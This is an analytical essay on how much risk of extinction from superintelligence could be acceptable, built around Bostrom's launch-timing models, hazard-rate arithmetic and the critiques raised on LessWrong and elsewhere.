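# Accepting AI risk when the alternative is eventual extinction

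## What it means for the status quo to end in extinction

Some people who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone still favour building it, because they expect the future without it to end in death too. They usually mean superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Its opponents fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to ban the research worldwide. Supporters answer that superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse ageing and protect humanity from other threats such as nuclear war and new bioweapons, so giving it up would also lead to deaths.

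In the simplest version of the choice, humanity can either refuse the technology and accept the baseline, which is whatever happens after a refusal, or take a gamble. The gamble carries some probability p of immediate catastrophe and a probability 1 − p of a longer future than the baseline offers. The acceptable risk is the highest p at which the gamble is at least as good as the baseline. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies that there is any "risk-free baseline" and likens the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation.

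That figure depends heavily on the alternative, and people who say "we all die anyway" can mean quite different things by it.

### Three endings

The nearest ending is the death of each person now alive. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years and counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is true of everyone now alive but not of humanity, which has continued after every earlier generation died.

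Extinction could also come from accumulated risk. In any given year, there may be a small chance that a nuclear war, an engineered virus or an asteroid will wipe out the species. If that chance never falls, extinction becomes almost certain over time. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument against halting economic growth in *The Risks of Stagnation*, an essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*. If growth stopped, he wrote, humanity "would simply stagnate at this high level of risk" until a war or an environmental disaster ended it.

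The Sun brightens as it ages and will become a red giant in about 5 billion years, but Earth will become unliveable well before that. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how long plants can last. If rock weathering draws carbon dioxide out of the air as sunlight strengthens, plants would starve between 1.35 and 1.84 billion years from now. If carbon dioxide stays level, heat would kill them between 1.68 and 1.87 billion years from now. Technology might push these dates back, and people might have left Earth by then.

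No one knows how long the universe will last. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, took one model of dark energy, the unexplained component that drives cosmic expansion, and found that its best fit to recent survey data ends in a collapse 33 billion years after the Big Bang, or roughly 19 billion years from now. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) has a similar collapse at about 35 billion years as one of three scenarios; in the other two the universe lasts for ever. Even in a universe that lasts for ever, life may not. Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that a civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy, so its total conscious lifetime is finite too, "although it can be astronomically long".

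Which of these endings matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so the whole loss is their deaths, and the end of the habitable Earth matters only if some of them live to see it. On an impersonal view, the interests of people who may come to exist count too. The deaths of people now alive are still bad, but they don't end the future, because later generations take over. The argument "Everyone dies anyway, so we should gamble for a vast future" wrongly combines the certainty of death from the first view with the billions of years at stake from the second, since the people who die anyway are mostly not the people who would live in that future.

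### Certain does not mean soon

The usual tool for risk that builds up year by year is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a person dies, or that humanity goes extinct, given survival so far. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, and the probability of surviving a cumulative risk of X is e^(−X). In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard, which adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12 over twelve months. The chance of surviving the year is then e^(−0.12), or about 89%, which leaves roughly an 11% chance of catastrophe. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

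Suppose humanity's hazard, its annual risk of extinction, stays constant at h forever. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), which shrinks towards zero as t grows, so eventual extinction is certain. The average survival time is 1/h years. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has 1,000 years left on average, with a 95% chance of surviving the next 50 years and a 37% chance of surviving the next 1,000. At a hazard of one in a million a year, extinction is still certain, but the average survival time is a million years.

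In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the same calculation in centuries. If each century of human life has value v and the risk of extinction per century is a constant r, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Extinction is certain under the status quo only on the assumption that the hazard doesn't fade. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) shows that the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the hazard, added up over all future time, is finite. In their basic model, a permanent halt to technological progress freezes the hazard at a constant level, so the total grows without limit and that chance is zero. By contrast, a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 500 years adds up to only about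 0.72 over all time, which leaves a 49% chance of never going extinct, physical limits aside. The claim that the status quo ends in extinction is therefore a forecast that the hazard won't fade fast enough. Someone who expects vaccines, treaties and better institutions to keep reducing it can reject that forecast and still agree that the present is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also observe that a growing literature on risky technology treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which it can't be if any risky technology already exists.

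In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk. State risk builds up for as long as one stays in a dangerous condition, such as a world full of nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes once, from moving from one condition to another. The p in the gamble is a transition risk, and accepting it is meant to lower state risk afterwards. As Gan notes, slowing down adds months of state risk and does not by itself reduce transition risk, which depends on how far the technology advances, not how fast. A slower pace lowers transition risk only if people use the extra time to make the next step safer.

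### How dangerous is the baseline?

Humanity's track record gives a decent upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in ten. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. The true natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Using the 2-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* instead lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000.

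Only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so survivorship bias could make the risk of extinction look too low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. In the simplest model it shifts their bounds by less than a factor of two, because the lucky survivors of a high hazard would mostly start doing science early and have only a short history behind them. The bias becomes severe if a species needs a nearly fixed period of close to 200,000 years before it can study its own past, which they consider implausible. Their bounds also fit the fossil record, in which the median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years after correcting for gaps.

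These are upper bounds, though, and they cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Even for natural dangers, the record may understate today's risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate ignores how the old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

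Human-made dangers are probably much larger, but there is no long record to measure them by. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a rough illustration using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one in a thousand such wars would end the species, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural extinction risk. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, and participants in a 2008 expert survey put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard Ord's judgements as partly guesswork, and Thorstad has criticised Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

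Ord's total also includes a one-in-ten risk from AI, which shouldn't count toward the baseline for a future that refuses AI. If we remove it and treat the dangers as independent, the remaining risk is about 7% a century, or a little under 0.08% a year. This figure assumes that nobody builds AI anyway.

### The basic test

Write B for the value of the baseline and S for the value of the future after a successful gamble, and count catastrophe as zero. The gamble is then worth (1 − p)S on average. Accepting is better than refusing if

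(1 − p)S > B, or equivalently p < 1 − B/S.

The acceptable risk depends only on the ratio between the values of the two futures. It is 50% if success doubles the value of the future and 90% if success multiplies it by ten.

The test in those two lines assumes that refusal is final, though in practice it may be possible to wait for a safer version. It also assumes that catastrophe is no worse than having no future at all. If some outcomes would be worse than that, the acceptable risk is lower. The test leaves out risk aversion, which is a preference for a safer prospect over a riskier one with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. It also leaves out pure time discounting, which means giving less weight to later welfare only because it is later.

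Here is an example to run through it. A civilisation faces an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, not far from the figure that Ord's numbers leave once AI is out. The gamble, if it succeeds, cuts this to 0.01%. Every year that the civilisation exists counts equally, up to a time horizon of H years, beyond which consequences don't count at all. The civilisation is still there in year t with probability e^(−ht), and summing those probabilities from now until H gives the expected number of years:

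(1 − e^(−hH))/h.

Putting in the two hazard rates gives the following.

| Horizon | Expected years if refused | Expected years after success | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2% |
| 100 years | 95.2 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 1,000 years | 632 | 952 | 34% |
| 10,000 years | 1,000 | 6,321 | 84% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

The short-horizon result is easy to check by hand. The chance of extinction over 50 years is 4.9% in the baseline and 0.5% after success. An extinction in that period comes about halfway through on average, so it removes about 25 of the 50 years, while a catastrophe today removes all 50. The result is therefore about half the difference between 4.9% and 0.5%, or 2.2%.

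The technology and the danger are the same in every row, yet the acceptable risk in the bottom row is about forty times that in the top row. Errors in the hazard rate matter less than one might expect. If the baseline hazard is 0.05% a year, half the assumed figure, the acceptable risk falls from 90% to 80% with no time limit, and from 2% to 1% with a 50-year limit. Two people could agree on every empirical question and still disagree about whether a 30% risk of killing everyone is reckless, because only one of them considers what happens after the next century.

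The choice of time horizon depends on whose lives a person counts and how long those lives could last, and the mathematics can't settle it. Fifty years is roughly right for someone who cares about people now alive and expects them to live ordinary lifespans. If the gamble would also extend those lives by centuries, the horizon is longer, and the relevant baseline is personal death rather than extinction. For someone who gives future generations equal weight, the horizon has no obvious end.

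Counting years, and not just the final outcome, also matters in this example. If the only aim is to survive to the horizon H, the comparison is between (1 − p)e^(−0.0001H) and e^(−0.001H). The acceptable risk is then 4% at 50 years and 59% at 1,000 years, and it approaches 100% as H grows. The feeling that the doomed have nothing to lose rests on this calculation, which gives no value to the thousand years that this civilisation can expect to survive before extinction.

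If the baseline includes only natural dangers, the gamble in the example makes no sense over any time horizon. A hazard of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.001% a year, already almost nine times lower than the hazard if the gamble succeeded. The case for this gamble therefore has to rest on human-made risk, the part of the baseline with the weakest evidence.

The physical end of the Earth hardly affects the table, because both futures would almost surely end long before then. It starts to matter when success removes nearly every other danger. If a successful gamble brought a billion safe years, against a baseline of 1,000, the acceptable risk would be 99.9999%, leaving a one-in-a-million chance of success. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the general view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. A civilisation threatened only by the Sun is also certain to lose its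 planet, but it has more than a billion years to find something better than the gamble.

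## Launch now or never, judged by the lifespans of people now alive

A civilisation threatened only by the Sun can wait to launch superintelligence, but nearly everyone alive today will die within a century if humanity never launches it. If only their interests count, the choice depends on how many years of life they stand to gain or lose. Bostrom begins with the simplest version of this choice, in which humanity launches superintelligence either immediately or never.

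### Forty years against 1,400

The baseline is Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years of life. He subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounds. This estimate is slightly low because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood, but using 45 years would barely change the result.

He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will end ageing. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes. If that chance stayed at 0.07%, the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. He considers this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

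With p as the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This is the basic test with years of life as the measure of value. The general version allows for a change in how good life is. Write m₀ and m₁ for a person's hazard rate before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant hazard m gives 1/m years on average, so the two futures are worth q₀/m₀ and q₁/m₁, and launching is better if

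p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after success is twice as good as life now, the acceptable risk rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. Bostrom also considers a more modest success, which does not affect ageing and adds only 20 years of life. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if all 60 years are twice as good as life now, and to 93% if they are ten times as good.

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, some readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary. He agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate the point. Changing the figure doesn't change the acceptable risk much. Even 400 years would give an acceptable risk of 90%, and replacing 1,400 years with a million adds less than three percentage points.

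Two other assumptions matter more. One is that people who refuse to launch have 40 years left and no other way to extend their lives. If ordinary medicine had a one-in-ten chance of defeating ageing in time for people now alive, also giving them 1,400 years, the baseline would average 176 years and the acceptable risk would fall to 87%. With an even chance, the acceptable risk would be 49%. One LessWrong commenter objected that the paper works out what such a breakthrough would imply but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom accepted that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch, though he noted that progress has been slow. He said much the same of cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods work well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

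The other assumption is that success reaches everyone. A commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the long lives. The average gain would then be less than five hours per person, and the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to about one in 80,000. If success reached one person in ten, the acceptable risk would be 77%, but the other nine would run that risk of death and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that some people and countries might gain more than others, but leaves the matter outside the paper's scope.

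The model is also a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares than it first appears, because they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. At a 99% risk of extinction, launching gives people 14 years on average, compared with 40 if they don't launch, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every assumption in the model and still refuse. The model does challenge people who would forgo superintelligence over a one-in-ten risk, because launching at that risk gives an average of 1,260 years. In the paper, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version he writes "plausible", which seems closer to what the model can support.

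### Surgery or Russian roulette

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison has advanced coronary artery disease and can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal attack each day. The operation might kill the patient, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. Suppose the patient has six months without the operation and 15 years if it succeeds. The formula gives an acceptable risk of 97%, just as it does for superintelligence.

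Bostrom offers this in place of the comparison to Russian roulette, which Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used in the title of a 2023 article for the magazine *Nautilus*. He also cites remarks by Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, as an example of the roulette comparison. Someone playing Russian roulette is presumably healthy and loses nothing by putting the gun down. Bostrom disputes that part of the comparison, and his objection has little to do with the odds. If putting the gun down meant dying in 40 years and surviving the shot meant living for 1,400, the same arithmetic would favour playing with five of the six chambers loaded.

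Surgery is a good comparison for what each person stands to gain, but a worse one for humanity as a whole. When an operation fails, the patient's children go on living. A failed launch would kill them too and prevent any later generations, as a commenter pointed out under Bostrom's post. The patient also decides whether to have the operation, whereas most of the people a launch would endanger have no say in it. Treating humanity as one patient works only if the years of people now alive are all that matters.

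### Deaths that were coming anyway

The blogger Nicholas Decker argues more bluntly, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that we are all going to die and that the only plausible way to prevent this is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. He describes extinction as "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He would rather develop AI at a substantial risk of extinction than stop it altogether, but he doesn't say how large a risk would be too large.

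The number of deaths among people now alive may be the same either way, but how long those people live is not. In Bostrom's model, each person loses 40 years in an immediate catastrophe, or about 320 billion years across eight billion people, and success has to make up for that loss. If the timing of death made no difference, any chance of success would justify a launch, and murder would not harm its victims, since they would have died eventually anyway.

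Decker argues for caring less about timing because the dead experience nothing, so being dead can't be bad for them. But if that is a reason not to mind losing 40 years, it is just as good a reason not to mind missing out on 1,400. The case for the gamble depends on counting the later years that success would add, so it must also count those that a catastrophe would take away, which turns Decker's argument into Bostrom's.

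Decker would leave future people out of the bargain. Almost any change in history, even a slightly delayed conception, changes who comes to exist, so he argues that the particular people who would be born in a world without AGI can't sensibly take part. He thinks it more responsible to follow the preferences of people alive now, who he believes would accept "some risk of death in exchange for immortality". They might, but he cites no survey, and "some risk" could mean 1% or 50%.

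### Killing 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. A LessWrong commenter built an objection on this. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years expected without a launch, so the launch is worth it by the model's standard. In a world of eight billion, this means killing 7.76 billion people so that 240 million can live that long. The commenter expects almost everyone to find that reprehensible.

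The commenter argues that a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse than sacrificing all but 240 million people, at least for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future. The 240 million could have descendants and carry on much of what we value, while the gamble would most likely leave nobody to do so. So anyone who refuses to sacrifice most of the population should refuse the gamble too.

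Bostrom replied that it could be "highly misleading" to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on the basis of this model. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97%, and it ignores how the years are distributed and whether extra years lose value. This is a fair description of the formula, although the paper's own results table is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He also argued that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes score the same. A lottery with equal chances would still leave people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would oppose.

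The point about inequality is a weak defense of the original gamble, because the outcome that everyone shares would most likely be death. The difference between killing people and allowing a risk is more serious, and probably explains much of the revulsion, though not all of it. If a fair lottery picked the 3% who survive, each person would face the same prospect as in the original gamble, a 97% chance of dying now and a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Someone who would refuse that prospect for themselves has a reason to reject both the lottery and the gamble, whoever does the killing. Many people probably would refuse it, because they don't value a 1,400-year life at 35 times a 40-year one. The simple model assumes that they do, but Bostrom relaxes this assumption in later models, where additional years count for less.

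Another commenter complained that the model has no outcome worse than death. A launch might leave a few powerful people in control of an obedient superintelligence and everyone else in inescapable servitude. The formula excludes this because it requires both quality weights to be positive. Adding a 10% chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as the good ones are good lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to 77%. Other readers doubted that anyone would bother to keep servants once machines could do everything better. The commenter answered that powerful people might do it to feel dominant rather than for economic reasons.

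The 97% refers to extinction. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher, "plausibly as high as 100%" on the given assumptions, because a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everyone. That is true only if the survivors go on to have long lives worth living, which seems a lot to assume under a misaligned superintelligence.

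### What people want besides years

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want an earlier one for a parent's. He expects these family concerns to roughly balance. On understanding the world, he said that most people already live among devices they can't explain, and that AI might help explain them. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he had "lamely" put off.

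We can get some idea of how much that wish would matter. Suppose each person values humanity's continuation as much as Y extra years of their own life, and humanity continues unless the launch kills everyone. The test becomes

p < 1 − (40 + Y)/(1,400 + Y).

For someone who cares about humanity's future as much as about their own remaining life, Y is 40 and the acceptable risk is still 94%. If they care ten times as much, it is 76%. To bring it down to 10%, they would have to value humanity's continuation as much as about 12,000 years of their own life, or 300 times what they have left. A mild concern for posterity therefore isn't nearly enough to justify the common view that a one-in-ten risk of extinction is outrageous, at least if all 1,400 years count in full and the only choice is now or never. Such concern matters more if people can wait for a safer launch.

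Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks most people care a lot about whether humanity continues. He wrote that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another commenter countered that people save little for the distant future, are having fewer children and, in one survey, didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

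Bostrom takes a position between them. Governments care somewhat about later generations, but he thinks they act more as if their aim were to help current citizens than to treat all possible future people equally. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. It might be one faction in what he calls a "moral parliament", and he wants to know how that faction would vote.

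This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it leaves out a great deal. The paper doesn't analyse which launch date would minimise existential risk, and Bostrom admits in his introduction on LessWrong that he may never write such an analysis. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He concludes that the paper's analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent".

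### A full cup

Some people don't want to live for 1,400 years. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer than that makes a life little better. The view resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to patients who haven't yet had a normal lifespan. But a fair innings depends on the normal lifespan, so it would grow if most people lived to 500, while a full cup would still be about 70 years.

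The view that years after 70 count for nothing lowers the 97% figure more than concern for posterity does. A 30-year-old can expect to enjoy 36 of the 40 years before turning 70. If success held mortality at a 20-year-old's level, that would rise to about 39.5 years, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 36/39.5, or about 9%. If success also doubled the quality of those years, the acceptable risk would be 54%. A 75-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose, having already lived all the years that count.

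Bostrom thinks that people who find this view attractive are confusing age with what usually comes with it. Extra years may have limited appeal when they bring illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, but that doesn't mean they would have limited appeal to someone with restored health whose friends and family were still alive. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted the time. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to trade time for health.

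The study is good evidence against the view that a life is complete at 70. It is much weaker evidence about whether someone's 900th year would be worth as much as their 40th, and the 97% figure depends on the assumption that it would be. People could reject the view that a life is complete at 70 and still think that each additional century matters less than the one before.

### Who has most to gain

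The figures so far are for a person with an average number of years left. Someone old or ill has fewer years to lose, so the same formula gives a higher acceptable risk. How much higher depends on what a successful launch would bring.

| Years left without superintelligence | Acceptable risk if success brings 1,400 years | Acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 25% |
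| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 95% |

If a successful launch brings 1,400 years of life, a student and a dying patient should both accept almost any risk of extinction. If it adds only 20 years, the risks they should accept differ sharply. At a 50% risk, launching would be far better than never launching for the patient, but worse for the student.

The acceptable risk also rises with how much success would improve people's quality of life. Suppose two people each have 40 years left and success would add 20. One is poor and would have a life four times as good afterwards, so the acceptable risk for that person is 83%. The other is already comfortable and would be only 10% better off, which gives 39%. The poor also tend to have fewer years left. Bostrom finds that the younger age of populations in poor countries doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives. This all assumes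 that the benefits would reach the poor, who would otherwise have no reason to accept any risk.

Many ethicists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and many of them would die before the odds improve. For example, suppose half the population has 60 years left, the other half has 10, and success adds 20 years for everyone. The acceptable risk is 36% if everyone counts equally and 43% if the years of the older half count double.

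The old have fewer years ahead of them, but they have already had more, so it isn't obvious that they are worse off. Giving double weight to the younger half instead lowers the figure to 32%. Bostrom argues against using years already lived to decide who is worse off. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. The child doesn't seem to have a stronger claim merely for having lived fewer years. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which are equal in this case. In rich countries, that would tend to give less weight to the young, who can expect longer total lives than most old people because medicine will keep improving. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out.

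The acceptable risk is lower if priority depends on how people's lives actually turn out. A catastrophe would cut almost everyone's life short, and the young would have the shortest lives of all, so a prioritarian would give those losses extra weight. Priority for the worse off favours the gamble most clearly when it goes to people who are badly off now, before anyone knows how the launch will go.

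## Waiting for a safer launch while people keep dying

A heart patient who turns down an operation this year can still have it next year, perhaps from a better surgeon. Similarly, if safety research makes launching superintelligence less dangerous over time, people who decline to launch it today may still do so later, though some people will die in the meantime. Launching now therefore has to be compared with launching later as well as with never launching.

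### The best time to launch

Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom lists among earlier work. Humanity faces a constant hazard h while it waits. A launch either wipes humanity out, with probability p, or makes it permanently safe, and p falls as safety work proceeds. The only aim is to reach the safe outcome eventually, so the years before the launch have no value in the model.

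Suppose the launch risk falls at a continuous rate r. Waiting a little longer raises the chance that the launch succeeds at a rate of rp. It also costs h(1 − p), because humanity might die out just before a launch that would have worked. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger, and the two are equal when

p = h/(h + r).

If the risk falls by 10% each year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity should launch once the risk has dropped to just under 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching that level takes 38 years, and the wait raises the overall chance of a safe outcome from 50% to 95%.

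In the same model, a civilisation that has to choose between launching now and never launching should accept almost any risk, because it would otherwise certainly die out. If it can launch later instead, it should turn down a 2% risk.

Bostrom's timing model applies this reasoning to people now alive and counts their years of life both before and after the launch. With m₀ and m₁ again standing for their hazards before and after success, and p₀ for the launch risk today, a launch at time t gives the average person

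(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the years that success brings. The total is highest when the launch risk reaches

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than that, the best time to launch is now. The formula is the same as Binder's except for the m₁ in the numerator, which is there because people still get a year of life from each year they wait.

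Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the annual risk of death is 1/40 before launch and 1/1,400 after, as in the now-or-never model. The first year of waiting cuts the launch risk from 50% to 45%, which adds 70 years to the life expectancy of anyone who lives to see the launch. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would give them 700 years on average, an expected loss of about 17 years. By the tenth year, the gain from waiting another year has shrunk to 27 years and the expected loss has grown to 28, because a safer launch would give people more years. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%.

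Extinction hazards are much lower than personal ones, so a civilisation can wait longer than a person can. The civilisation in the earlier example faces a hazard of 0.1% a year, which success would cut to 0.01%. It should wait about 39 years.

| | People now alive | The civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk if the alternative is never | 97% | 90% |
| Risk at the best time to launch | 19% | 0.8% |
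| Wait, starting from a 50% risk | 9 years | 39 years |
| Expected years with no launch | 40 | 1,000 |
| Expected years with a launch now | 700 | 5,000 |
| Expected years with a launch at the best time | 910 | 9,580 |

The figures of 97% and 90% come from comparing a launch with a permanent ban, not with a delay. At a 50% risk, launching now is far better than never launching, both for the people and for the civilisation, but it is still a mistake because delaying is better. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for his book with Soares, Yudkowsky makes the same objection to people who want to gamble now for the sake of the dying. He calls "now or never" a "false dichotomy".

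The now-or-never comparison leaves out safety progress. Without any progress, r is zero in the formula and the threshold becomes 1 − m₁/m₀, which is 97% for people now alive and 90% for the civilisation. Using those figures as a guide to action therefore means assuming that nobody will ever make the launch safer.

### Fast and slow progress

How long to wait depends on how quickly the launch risk falls, but faster progress doesn't always mean a shorter wait. Every row of the next table assumes a starting launch risk of 50%.

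| Yearly fall in launch risk | People: launch at | People: wait | Civilisation: launch at | Civilisation: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | 90% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | 8% | 181 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 0.8% | 39 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 0.13% | 8.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.04% | 3.1 years |

Waiting long makes little sense if safety progress is very fast, because most of the danger is gone within a year or two and the launch can go ahead at a risk of 1%. It also makes little sense if progress is very slow, because people die faster than the launch gets safer. If a 50% risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, people now alive are better off launching immediately, at the full 50%. The longest waits come between these extremes, and from a 50% start they never exceed ten years.

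A civilisation that faces only a small hazard has much less reason to give up on slow progress. If the hazard is 1% a year, it should wait nearly two centuries, by which time everyone now alive would ordinarily be dead. The two points of view conflict most sharply here, even given the same facts.

Bostrom finds that a very high starting risk usually justifies a longer wait but not a permanent ban. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 10% a year, people now alive should wait 15.9 years. If it falls by 1% a year, they should wait 35.5 years and then launch at a 69% risk, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably still consider too high. A permanent ban is the best choice only if the risk is above 97% and never falls. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The dispute is therefore largely about what would make the risk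 fall, and how fast.

Errors are easy to make in this kind of modelling. A LessWrong reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model found that his table gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, when the right answer is 31.4 years. Houlden's 2024 extension of an economic model, *The AI Dilemma*, which includes the option of pausing for safety work, also had an error. A correction a year later reported that the code had stopped at local optima instead of finding the best solution overall, and that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

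### The price of a year

Bostrom's annual hazard of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. In a population of eight billion, it implies 200 million deaths a year. The real figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8% of the population. It is lower because most people are fairly young and mortality rises steeply with age.

This matters because the best time to launch depends on the chance of dying in the coming year, not on the average lifespan. If the annual chance of dying is 0.8%, people now alive should wait until the launch risk falls to about 6%, which takes almost 20 years if the risk starts at 50%. They would be older by then and dying at a faster rate, so the best wait is between 9 and 20 years. The correction doesn't overturn the model, but it roughly doubles the wait that the model can justify.

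A little concern for future generations has a similar effect. The reader who found the misprint also considered people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a purely self-interested person would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to accept 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. In every case the reader tried, the launch moved back by at least four years.

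If the choice is now or never, people would reject a 10% risk only if they valued posterity as much as 12,000 years of their own lives. If they can wait, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, valuing posterity at about 1,000 years is enough for them to wait until the risk reaches 10%. That is still 25 times as many years as the average person has left. The threshold is lower because waiting a few more years gives up only a small part of what success would bring, while refusing forever gives up all of it.

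### A short pause at the end

The model so far has the launch risk falling at a steady rate, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic. Before anyone has built AGI, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once a system is ready to deploy, they can study it directly, test it in confined settings and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress at that point, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

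He uses illustrative numbers for this in his multiphase model. After AGI becomes available, the risk falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that. This version also discounts later years, treats life after success as twice as good, and gives less weight to years added to an already long life.

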